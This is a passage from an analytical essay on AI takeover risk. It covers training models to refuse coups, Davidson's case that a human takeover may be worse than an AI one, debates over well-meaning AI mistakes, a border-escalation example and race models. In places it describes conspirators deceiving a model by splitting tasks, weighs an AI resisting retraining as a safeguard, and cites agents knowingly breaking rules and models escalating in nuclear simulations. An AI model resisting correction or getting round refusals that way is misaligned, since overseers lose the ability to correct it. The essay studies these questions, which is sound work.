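Training AI to refuse might restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide. Anthropic tries to train its Claude models this way. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts that the company's guidelines compare Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The guidelines tell Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

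The guidelines come from *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to serve its clients like a contractor who builds what they ask for but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. It also wants Claude to have no hidden agendas, which would rule out a secret loyalty if the training worked.

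A conspirator could try to get around such a refusal by dividing a coup into tasks that look innocent, or by lying about what they were for, as the spies did when they persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive security work. Legitimacy can also be hard to judge. If a president and a parliament each accuse the other of staging a coup, an AI that refuses the wrong one could help the plotters. Human officers would face the same difficulty, but they would probably disagree with one another, while many copies of one model might all make the same mistake.

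The people in charge of the model could also retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that further training can cheaply undo the effects of safety training in current models. According to *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic has not said who is in charge of changing the constitution or who has to approve the changes. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that Anthropic's talk of constitutions and virtue risks obscuring who has the power to shape the AI's behaviour. A national constitution limits a government partly because the government can't rewrite it at will, but Anthropic's constitution depends on the company it is supposed to restrain.

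An AI that resisted retraining would be a more serious obstacle to a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that an AI's tendency to preserve its goals, which others usually regard as a danger, might make some kinds of misuse harder. But if the goals were flawed, its developers couldn't correct them. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its goals or switch it off, but this also lets people put it to a new purpose. Anthropic gives safety priority over Claude's own ethical judgement because it worries that its attempts to give Claude good values will fail.

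A model that refused to help conspirators but allowed retraining could still be a useful safeguard. The conspirators would again need some human cooperation, though only from a few specialists who could retrain the model and would keep quiet about it, and an audit might catch them.

Even this limited refusal departs from pure obedience. Suppose that Anthropic's leaders trained Claude to refuse and later ordered it to help them take over a government. If Claude refused, it would be following their earlier wishes over their current ones. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's terms, its alignment with them would be only static, becoming misalignment when they changed their minds. One could still call Claude intent-aligned by saying that its real principal is the public, or that the leaders would not want the coup if they thought about it properly. But then somebody has to decide whom the AI serves,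 or which of its principal's wishes count.

Training an AI to refuse also requires developers to decide in advance what makes a use of power illegitimate. They can't leave this moral and political question until after they have solved alignment if they want AI to refuse the first person who tries to use it for a coup.

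## Would a takeover by AI be worse than a takeover by people?

How much a source of catastrophe matters depends on how likely it is to cause one and how bad that catastrophe would be. Suppose there is a 6% chance that misaligned AI takes over the world and a 3% chance that people do so with obedient AI. If both takeovers would destroy all of humanity's potential, misaligned AI accounts for twice as much expected loss. If a takeover by misaligned AI would instead destroy only half of that potential, the expected losses are equal.

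The comparison also affects how much alignment is worth. If a little more progress on alignment turned an AI takeover into a human one, and the human takeover was worse, that progress would do harm.

### Davidson's case for preferring AI

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. He gives his reasons in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note published with a warning of low confidence in its methods and conclusions.

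Davidson first compares where people and AI get their values. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty. People also learn during their lives that some selfish behaviour benefits them, because nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely, and much of its training rewards it for being kind and honest. Davidson therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

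The people who seized power would not be randomly chosen, and he expects them to be unusually self-obsessed and callous. They might also hurt people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. An AI able to take over would probably be too intelligent to make some of the disastrous mistakes a human ruler might make, though a ruler who took advice from AI could avoid them too.

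Davidson also sees reasons for doubt. Callous people often mistreat others to get ahead, so a ruler with nothing left to gain might behave better. Future training may also do less to make AI kind. As text from the internet runs out, developers may train AI mostly on tasks such as writing software, scored by a program. This rewards an AI for using resources well and for avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. An AI with these drives might fill the future with things of almost no value to people. Davidson thinks it would still have some training in kindness, so it might waste much of the future but create a lot of value in the rest.

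The attack on Hugging Face makes this worry more pressing, although the investigators did not study how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

Davidson's note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew many objections on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk. One commenter argued that kind behaviour in training reveals little about what a very capable AI wants, because developers would reward an AI that was biding its time just as much as a kind one. Another, who compared Claude to an alien that is nice to us only because it has to be, conceded that the version of Claude available then would probably stay kind even if it thought it controlled the world. But he expected an AI that really could rule the world to have a very different mind.

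### The selection effect

Even if AI has better values than people on average, AI that takes over could have worse values than people who take over. Suppose we score values so that higher is better, and people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. Suppose also that AI has a mean of 1, which is better than about 84% of people, but a spread of 3. The larger spread represents our uncertainty about what AI will value, so it could be large even if all AI systems turned out to have similar values.

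Now suppose that only agents with scores below −1 would seize power. Their average score is:

$$E[Q \mid Q < c] = \mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *Q* is the score, *c* is the cut-off of −1, *μ* is the mean and *σ* is the spread. *φ(z)* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ(z)* is the share of the curve below *z*. For people, the average score below the cut-off is 0 − 1 × 1.525, or about −1.5. For AI it is 1 − 3 × 1.265, or about −2.8. AI's average is lower because its wider spread puts more of its possible scores far below the cut-off.

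Davidson uses a graph to make this point but then says that the cut-off is not quite the right way to think about it. An agent with good aims may also want power, because power would help it achieve them. The main thing that stops an agent from seizing power is its respect for the law and other people's freedom or, in the case of AI, its willingness to let people correct it. If AI took over, we would learn that developers had failed to make it corrigible, but they might still have had some success in giving it good values.

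The table shows how much this matters. In the last two rows, willingness to be corrected determines who seizes power, and the share of each group that does so is the same as in the first row (about 16% of people and 25% of AI).

| Assumption | Average for people who seize power | Average for AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| AI has a spread of 1 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
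| People seize power only if they score below −3 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Willingness to be corrected has a correlation of 0.3 with good values | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Willingness to be corrected is unrelated to good values | 0 | 1 |

If the correlation is the same for AI and people, a takeover by AI is better in this example than one by people whenever the correlation is below about 0.44. The correlation may well be higher for people, since those who would override everyone else's wishes tend to be callous in other ways, and this would favour AI further. But we don't know any of these numbers for AI that could take over the world, so we can only use the example to identify which facts would settle the question.

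The commenter evhub thinks Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it's hard. If alignment is hard, AI would be more likely to take over and more likely to have terrible values when it did. If so, we can't estimate how likely an AI takeover is separately from how bad it would be. Most AI takeovers would happen in the worlds where AI's values were worst, even if AI would probably have good values in most of the worlds we can imagine.

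Another commenter pointed out that extra alignment work matters most when alignment could narrowly succeed or narrowly fail. The AI in those cases would be nearly aligned, so it would be more likely than most misaligned AI to keep some human values. That makes Davidson's conclusion more plausible as a guide to how much more alignment work to do than as a claim about AI takeovers in general.

### How strange would AI's values be?

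The main reason to prefer a human ruler is that we know roughly what people like. Most want happiness, love, friendship and games, and even a cruel ruler probably wants some of these for himself and his friends. An AI might pursue goals unrelated to any of these things and leave a future with nothing of value in it.

Davidson doubts that AI would have such alien goals. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI learn, so AI will probably want things that people can understand, and developers will try hard to make those things good. A commenter replied that trained systems often learn goals different from the intended ones, and later mentioned a system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. Someone else objected that AI could fail to want what we tell it to want and still want something we can understand. The first commenter accepted the criticism.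 He still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, but knew of no strong evidence for this.

The objection doesn't help Davidson very much, because a goal can be easy to understand and still be worthless. Everyone knows what a measuring ruler is, but a universe full of them would be no better than one full of something we had never heard of. His case depends more on whether developers succeed in giving AI good goals than on whether people could describe those goals.

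### Would a human ruler keep people alive?

One commenter argued that an AI takeover would be much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants extinction and many AI goals would lead to it. Another replied that we can't infer from history what people would do with absolute power, because nobody has ever had it, and even past conquerors needed other people's cooperation. This commenter suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with AI he preferred.

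The first commenter answered that most human desires beyond physical needs are about other people, so a tyrant who wants everyone to love or fear him needs people to do so. His opponent suspected that AI companions would satisfy the tyrant just as well, and added that being kept alive to fear a tyrant is little comfort. They also disagreed about how much survival is worth. If even a small population lives on under a tyrant, a later generation might free itself, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good reason to think extinction is worse, but it is weaker if obedient AI can keep a regime in power forever.

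Distance might limit the damage a human ruler could do. Another commenter thought that dictators rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so a human takeover might be terrible near the ruler but leave most of the universe fairly good. A critic questioned whether a dictator would let anyone live freely out there, since he might instead send machines to collect all the matter they could reach and use it to keep himself alive for as long as possible. Such a ruler would have the kind of open-ended goal that people fear in AI.

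### Where facts don't settle the question

Two people could agree on every fact about two possible futures and still disagree about which was worse. In one future, for example, an AI might kill everyone and build a flourishing civilisation of conscious machines. In the other, a human dictator might let most people live but keep them in fear and allow nobody to settle beyond Earth.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, explains why. The article distinguishes the process of going extinct from the lasting state of being extinct, and describes three views:

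- On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.
- On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what humanity would lose afterwards, such as art, science and the lives of future people. Some who hold these views estimate that at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people could live in the future, so for them this loss far outweighs 8 billion deaths.
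- Pro-extinctionists think that a world without people would be better than one with them, though most of them would condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

Someone with an equivalence view would probably prefer the dictator, since the AI cuts 8 billion lives short. Someone with a further-loss view could prefer either, depending on whether the machine civilisation replaces what humanity would have lost or lacks something that only people could provide.

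The word "extinction" can hide this disagreement. Torres points out that Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI that killed us. By that definition, the AI in the example would not have caused human extinction.

Matthew Barnett applies this kind of reasoning to alignment in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He argues that alignment could be roughly neutral under total utilitarianism, the view that we should create as much welfare as possible, no matter whose it is. Misaligned AI might be conscious and enjoy getting what it wants, even if that is only paperclips. Octopuses and people probably evolved consciousness separately, which suggests to him that consciousness isn't rare. He also argues that people aren't especially devoted to creating welfare, since few are total utilitarians and he expects most people with aligned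 AI to spend their wealth on themselves and their families.

Barnett is not a strict utilitarian, and he thinks alignment is clearly good for people alive today. His argument is about aligned AI in general, not dictators. But if it is right, the case for preferring a dictator to AI is even weaker, because a dictator would serve only his own preferences.

Some of Barnett's premises are factual. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he accepts that a utilitarian could consistently want to delay AI if misaligned systems would lack morally valuable consciousness or cause immense suffering. An AI could cause such suffering without sadism. If pain were an efficient way to guide its worker machines, an AI indifferent to suffering might build billions that felt pain. This weakens Davidson's point that cruelty for its own sake is a human trait.

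Paul Christiano had taken up the same question in a 2018 essay. He described a simulated Earth on which evolution produces an intelligent civilisation. If its members seemed decent, we might be content to give them the real world, even though nobody had aligned them with us. But he did not expect most misaligned AI to be like that. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he compared AI to the companies we create as well as the children we raise, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise something like profit.

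In the discussion of his essay, Christiano also argued that if nobody tries to create valuable lives, far fewer will arise as a side effect of other goals than could have existed. Suppose deliberate effort creates a thousand times as much welfare from the same resources as arises by accident. A civilisation that devoted only 1% of its resources to that effort would then create about 11 times as much welfare as one that devoted none. Human society might well reach 1%, because it includes some altruists. A dictator might not, so this argument supports keeping power in many people's hands much more than it supports letting one person rule instead of AI.

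Christiano's best guess was that the most important question in moral philosophy at the time was which AI would make a good successor. He also called the question time-sensitive. If people answer it only after an AI has taken over, they may no longer be able to act on the answer.

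## Can obedient AI turn a well-meaning person's mistake into a catastrophe?

AI could do enormous damage without anyone seizing power or wishing harm. A well-meaning leader might give a bad order to an AI that carries it out faithfully, or an AI trying to help might misunderstand the world. Well-meaning rulers have done great harm before, because power magnifies their mistakes. If mistakes like these could easily destroy humanity's future, much of the danger would remain even with AI that tries to do what people want.

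### Why motivation might matter most

Rohin Shah separates giving AI the right motivation from making it competent. He contrasted this with defining the right behaviour exactly and then building AI that optimises for it, where even a slight error in the definition could lead to terrible results. Shah expected a helpful AI's mistakes to be less dangerous. An incompetent helper would probably cause small problems, and one whose motives were slightly wrong might still accept correction.

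Good motivation doesn't require perfect knowledge. Shah could easily imagine a person who sincerely tried to help him, but not one who always knew the best way to achieve his goals.

Shah allowed that a helpful AI could cause human extinction by mistake, for instance by building a more advanced AI that didn't share its motives. In that case, an honest mistake would lead to a takeover by misaligned AI.

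Wei Dai, a critic of this division, raised a similar case. Suppose a program that imitates a well-meaning person asks a superintelligent system a careless question, which leads that system to pursue a harmful aim. Shah called this a failure of competence, because the imitation never wanted to destroy the world. Christiano said that the two programs together are not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. The same disaster can therefore count for or against the claim about misaligned AI, depending on whether we classify it by how it began or by what did the damage.

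### How a helpful AI could corrupt people's values

Dai's main objection is that an AI could damage the values of the people it is trying to help. Machine-learning systems often fail when they meet situations unlike those in their training, and people can design inputs that fool them. Dai saw no reason to think human values are free of similar weaknesses. He described several ways in which a helpful AI might trigger them:

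- It could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up.
- It could offer them things they can't resist, such as far more addictive versions of video games and social media.
- While looking for ways to improve the world, it could find outcomes that people approve of only because their judgement fails in those cases.
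- It could give them moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because they asked for its help in thinking a question through.

Dai considered this danger about as large as the danger from badly motivated AI. He put the chance of each above 20% if superhuman AI arrives before the world has gone through about 20 more years' worth of change. He gave no calculation for these estimates and said he wasn't sure how to argue for them.

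Christiano agreed the problem was real, but thought people who cared about it could already do a lot to protect themselves. In the extreme case, someone could think in isolation and at their own pace while aligned AI looked after their resources. He thought the bigger obstacle was that most people don't care much about how their values change.

Flattery could make Dai's problem worse. Since people may prefer to hear that they are right, training a model on their feedback could reward it for endorsing their mistakes. A model that had learned to seek approval would be misaligned with a user who wanted honest advice. But a model could also endorse a bad plan because it made the same mistake as the user, and the user might not be able to tell this from flattery.

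### Good intentions and false beliefs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, argues that an AI with good intentions could carry out a sophisticated plan that was catastrophic for its user. One of her examples is an AI that works out what people want by watching what they do. If its assumptions about human behaviour are wrong, it might infer entirely the wrong goal, for instance that someone who works every weekend doesn't want free time. Kosoy asked where the boundary lies between misunderstanding what a user wants and pursuing something unrelated. Shah thought the system she described would not be aligned, but he acknowledged that the boundary was fuzzy.

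Her stranger example involves a helpful AI, Alpha, and a hostile superintelligence, Beta. Alpha comes to believe that it is probably living in a simulation that Beta controls. It then takes an irreversible action because it expects its user to approve, as the user in Beta's simulation would. But Alpha is in our world, where the action serves Beta and harms the user. Few people will worry about this exact scenario, but it shows how a false belief could consistently push a well-meaning AI towards disaster, whereas random errors might partly cancel out.

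Shah accepted that this was possible in theory but said it would be quite surprising, especially if developers had trained the AI to accept correction. He argued that if Alpha could predict its user would object and acted anyway, it wouldn't be correctable and could hardly be called aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might be unable to predict the objection. She also thought Shah had conceded her point, because he was now relying on correctability as well as good intentions.

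Kosoy wanted developers to prove mathematically that an AI would perform well under realistic assumptions. Shah doubted that anyone could do this for something as complicated as the real world, and used a game to explain why he preferred a less perfect solution. In the game, someone flips a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether there were more heads than tails without seeing the flips. You can easily build a machine that reports each flip with a 1% chance of error, or you can try to build a perfect one, which you have only a 50% chance of finishing in time.

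The imperfect machine would give you the right answer about 97% of the time. If you tried to build the perfect one, you would get the right answer only 75% of the time, because you would have to guess whenever you failed to finish it. But this comparison supports Shah's argument only because the imperfect machine is rarely wrong. Nobody knows how often a well-motivated AI would make a disastrous mistake, and a 3% chance of one would be a large risk if humanity's future were at stake.

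Greater intelligence may not remove such mistakes. Anthropic describes a 2023 study by Sohl-Dickstein in which experts ranked people, animals, AI models and organisations by intelligence and, separately, by how coherently they behave. The experts tended to judge the smarter ones less coherent. The study measured only impressions, but Hägele and colleagues found in experiments that models' errors became more erratic the longer the models reasoned. Erratic errors are less likely to produce the sophisticated plans that Kosoy fears, but a single one could still be disastrous if the AI controlled weapons.

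### Could the AI ask first?

Shah's main defence is that a well-motivated AI could ask before doing anything drastic. He compared it to an employee who knows which decisions need a manager's approval. The AI could take on new kinds of work gradually, giving people time to decide what they want. People could refuse to approve anything with a large impact until they had thought about it carefully.

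Dai replied that an AI can't tell which actions are irreversible in an important way unless it already knows what matters. Almost everything we do is irreversible in some respect. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might think humanity should never settle space, because settlement could create far more suffering. For that person, a year spent on anything other than preventing settlement could be an irreversible loss, while most people would see nothing drastic in spending a year that way.

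Dai also thought that just asking a person could be dangerous. He compared people to a badly designed AI that is confused about its own goals and has passed safety tests in only a narrow range of situations. A much more powerful AI could mislead them by asking about a choice they weren't equipped to judge. To avoid this, the AI would need to break the choice into smaller questions and work out what the person would say if they could safely consider the whole. That takes competence, the part of the problem Shah wanted to leave for later.

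Shah answered with a looser rule. The AI would mostly preserve the status quo, and would get approval before doing anything people would find crazy. He thought it could learn from history that power corrupts and that people dislike the results. But he admitted he didn't know how to deal with future dangers unlike past ones.

Alexander Turner, who later proved the theorem about power-seeking, suggested a way to recognise drastic actions without knowing what people value. An AI could check how much an action would change its ability to achieve many different goals, even randomly chosen ones. In simplified form:

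$$\text{impact}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|V_i(a)-V_i(\text{nothing})\right|$$

Here $V_i(a)$ is how well the AI could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a*, and $V_i(\text{nothing})$ is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing. Destroying a city would probably score highly because it would affect so many goals. Turner thought a measure like this would miss only negligible harms. But a false moral argument might persuade someone to want terrible things while hardly changing what the AI could achieve. The measure therefore seems better suited to stopping a missile strike than to preventing the corruption Dai fears.

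Shah eventually suspected that he had been asking how to get AI to do what people want, while Dai had been asking how to make the future go well. Shah expected the solutions to Dai's problems to come mostly from changing what people do, and was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate. Dai asked why people couldn't also coordinate to delay AI until someone had solved the motivation problem. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on limits in advance than to stop something already under way. Dai pointed out that people could once have limited AI development in advance too.

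That leaves Shah without a clear account of how people would protect their values. Dai proposed building AI that is as good at philosophy as at technical work, so that a user could ask it whether an argument was sound or just manipulative. This might help, but the user would have to trust the AI's answer to the kind of question people find hardest to check.

### From a border order to a war

An invented example shows how obedient AI could lead to disaster. A government that doesn't want a war orders its defence AI to answer every border violation immediately with twice the force, hoping to deter further violations. The neighbouring government, which doesn't want a war either, has given its own AI the same order.

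One night, a navigation fault sends a patrol drone across the border. Both countries' AIs do exactly what their governments told them to do. The first country's AI responds by destroying two targets. The neighbour's AI detects the attack and destroys four, and the first country's AI then destroys eight. The tenth response destroys 1,024 targets. If each response takes five minutes, all this happens in less than an hour, perhaps before either leader has had a full briefing.

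If each response is *k* times as large as the attack it answers, the size of the *n*th response is:

$$x_n = x_0k^n$$

Here $x_0$ is the size of the original violation. The table sets this to 1 and shows what happens under different orders.

| How each AI responds | *k* | Size of the tenth response |
|---|---|---|
| With twice the force | 2 | 1,024 |
| With 20% more force | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| With 10% less force | 0.9 | 0.35 |
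| With 10% less force, but it overestimates every attack by 20% | 1.08 | 2.2 |

In the last row, both governments have ordered restraint, but the fighting still grows because their systems misjudge what is happening. Restraint by one government may not be enough either. If one AI responds with 20% less force than it receives and the other with 50% more, each pair of responses multiplies the force used by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2.

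An AI that only follows the order would keep responding to attacks, but one that asks questions could see after a few responses that the fighting was heading towards a war and check with its government whether to continue. Since each AI in the example attacks only in answer to an attack, a pause by either would end the exchange.

Whether that AI is aligned depends on why it didn't ask. If it knew that its government would not want a war over a stray drone, it followed the words of the order and ignored what the government wanted, which is a failure of alignment by Christiano's definition. If it didn't understand where the fighting was heading, it was well-motivated but incompetent. If the government had considered the danger and told it never to ask, the AI did what the government wanted, and the mistake was the government's. Only the last two cases clearly count against the claim that misaligned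 AI is the main source of catastrophe.

A government might well forbid its AI to ask questions before acting. If enemy missiles will arrive in 10 minutes and officials need 20 to decide, an AI that waits for their decision could lose its country's weapons before it can use them. Even if the AI did ask, that might not prevent the war, because officials who hear only that the neighbour has just destroyed hundreds of targets could easily approve the next attack.

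A war like this could kill a great many people without destroying humanity's future. It would be much more likely to become an existential catastrophe if the systems controlled large nuclear arsenals, or if other countries had given similar orders and joined in.

### Would current models back down?

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The taboo against using nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating, although they rarely launched a full strategic nuclear attack. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and the conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible. Even under acute pressure, no model withdrew or gave the other side what it wanted, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

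These results undermine the assumption behind the order in the border example, that a forceful response would deter the other side. They also suggest that replacing a fixed rule with a model's own judgement might not prevent a war. But the models were playing leaders, so the simulation doesn't show whether a model serving a real government would stop to ask for instructions. A model might also take more risks in a simulation than it would with real weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* warns that such simulations are useful for analysing strategy only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason.

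The security incidents of 2026 suggest that developers can't yet reliably train AI to stop and ask when an order would lead to an outcome its principal wouldn't want. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it realised its mistake, but another carried on, and investigators found no agent at Hugging Face that tried to alert a human. Shah could fairly reply that many of the agents at Hugging Face knew they were breaking the rules, so they were not the well-motivated AI he had in mind. But his defence depends on developers being able to train AI that does stop and ask.

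## If developers knowingly release unsafe AI because rivals are racing, whose failure is it?

Developers may release an AI knowing that it won't reliably stop and ask. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new system has aims nobody intended. The company expects a rival to release an equally risky system next month, so it releases its own now. If the system then causes a catastrophe that nobody wanted, the company will still have chosen to take the risk.

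Someone who traces the catastrophe to the AI's aims will call it misalignment, while someone who traces it to the company's decision may call it recklessness. Others may point to the competition and say that any company in that position would have done the same. If such cases make up a large part of the danger, whether misaligned AI counts as the main source of catastrophe could depend on which description we use.

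### Accidents, misuse and structure

People who study AI risk often divide it into misuse and accidents. In an accident, the AI behaves in a way its makers didn't intend, as when a self-driving car misjudges the road and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm and away from what led up to it. They added a structural perspective to examine how incentives and competition push people towards dangerous choices.

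The perspectives differ on what change might have prevented the harm. Someone worried about misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or deny them access to the technology. Someone worried about accidents wants more skilful or more patient engineers. Someone taking the structural perspective considers that changing any one person's behaviour might leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

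One of their examples is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

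Armies face similar pressure. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

Adding a structural category doesn't make such cases easier to count. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sort the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. The company that released a doubtful system to beat its rival could belong under the last three, because it was racing, it ignored its own tests, and its AI had aims that nobody intended. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise treats structural risks as overlapping with accidents and misuse. Reserving the term "structural risk" for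 cases where structure is especially important gives the category vague boundaries.

### Does "accident" excuse the developer?

The AI researcher David Krueger criticized the division of existential risk from AI into accidents and misuse in a 2023 post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks most of this risk is structural, like climate change. Even the doom scenarios of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, involve races and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners.

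Krueger argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable, which excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the disaster. Neither word fits people who accept some risk of destroying the world for a large personal benefit. Krueger thinks most people are selfish enough to do this, though almost nobody wants the world destroyed.

Rohin Shah disagreed in a comment on Krueger's post, pointing out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse developers, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. A reply called this a good point but added that blaming developers can make the solution look too simple. People may think developers just need to be more careful, when the incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

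Someone else suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". The objection was that this would shift attention from the AI to its makers. Researchers who don't feel reckless might conclude they have nothing to worry about, and everyone else might argue about the developers' psychology instead of studying the AI's properties. This is a good objection if nobody knows how to align AI, because then even a careful developer could build a misaligned system. It is weaker for the racing company, whose tests had already found the problem.

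A simpler distinction also came out of the discussion: whether the people who switched on an AI that kills everyone wanted it to do so. On this view, a would-be dictator losing control of his AI counts as an accident, since his plans made no difference to the outcome. Krueger's side answered that a known side effect isn't an accident.

The simpler distinction is the right one for the claim about misaligned AI, because a company can know that its AI has an aim without intending it to have that aim. Krueger's objection matters more for deciding what to do next, since a company that ignores one warning may also ignore a better one.

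### Why would careful teams cut corners?

A race can be dangerous even if nobody in it is malicious or foolish. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team receives a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

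If a rival succeeds, a team gets a payoff of 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both start with a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. In the half of cases it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005 overall. The team gains more than it loses by lowering its safety level, and the other team has the same incentive.

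Both developers keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each developer now expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe, but neither can do better by becoming more careful alone.

With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives:

$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

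The left side of the first equation is what a team gains from a small cut in safety, and the right side is what the team loses. If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows how the result changes.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
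| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |

More teams or more enmity between them makes the race more dangerous. A larger *μ* makes it safer, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

Knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. In the example with two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays there if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader only slightly ahead of a hated rival takes very few precautions.

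These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which exaggerates the danger if AI is fairly safe by default. It also assumes that full precautions always work, which nobody can promise for advanced AI. It describes a single race with one winner, while real companies release new models every few months and can respond to one another. It still shows that sensible teams can end up taking risks they would all prefer to avoid.

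### Counting the same catastrophes differently

Of ten hypothetical, equally bad catastrophes, four involve misaligned AI that takes everyone by surprise, three involve misaligned AI that a developer releases despite warnings, and three are misuse. Misalignment accounts for seven of the ten if we count the releases despite warnings as misalignment, and four if we don't.

| The three releases against warnings count as | Misalignment | Misuse | Recklessness |
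|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 70% | 30% | – |
| Recklessness | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Misuse | 40% | 60% | – |

Each row covers the same ten catastrophes, but misalignment accounts for most of the danger only in the first. In the second it is still the largest source but accounts for no more than half, and in the third it is a smaller source than misuse.

Asking what would have prevented each of the ten catastrophes avoids the argument over labels. Successful alignment would have prevented seven, heeding the warnings three, and stopping misuse three. These add up to 13 because the three releases against warnings count twice. Each needed both a misaligned AI and a developer willing to release it, so either successful alignment or heeding the warnings would have prevented it.

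Under the claim's definition of misaligned AI, 70% is the correct share. Someone who moves the three reckless releases to another category is answering the question of who was to blame instead. But the 70% doesn't show that alignment research is the best way to prevent all seven catastrophes, since better decisions by developers could also have prevented three of them.

### Does each label call for a different remedy?

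The labels suggest different remedies at first. People who focus on accidents want AI that is easier to understand and copes better with unfamiliar situations. Those who focus on misuse want to restrict access and punish offenders. For structural problems, Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to regulation and legal liability, which change the incentives of every competitor at once. They think this is harder between countries because no world authority can enforce the rules.

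A better test for misalignment wouldn't have stopped the racing company, which already knew its system was suspect. One commenter on Krueger's post similarly thought that, for reducing structural risk, finding out which actions are dangerous and stopping people from taking them mattered more than finding new ways to get AI to do impressive things, safely or otherwise.

Technical work can still change a developer's incentives. If researchers found a way to align AI that took almost no extra time and barely reduced performance, companies would have little reason to skip it, even in a fierce race. In the model, this resembles a rise in *μ*, and in the table, doubling *μ* lowers the chance of disaster among five hostile teams from 80% to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. Similarly, the engineers in the Uber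 case would have had less reason to switch off the emergency brake if it had been more accurate.

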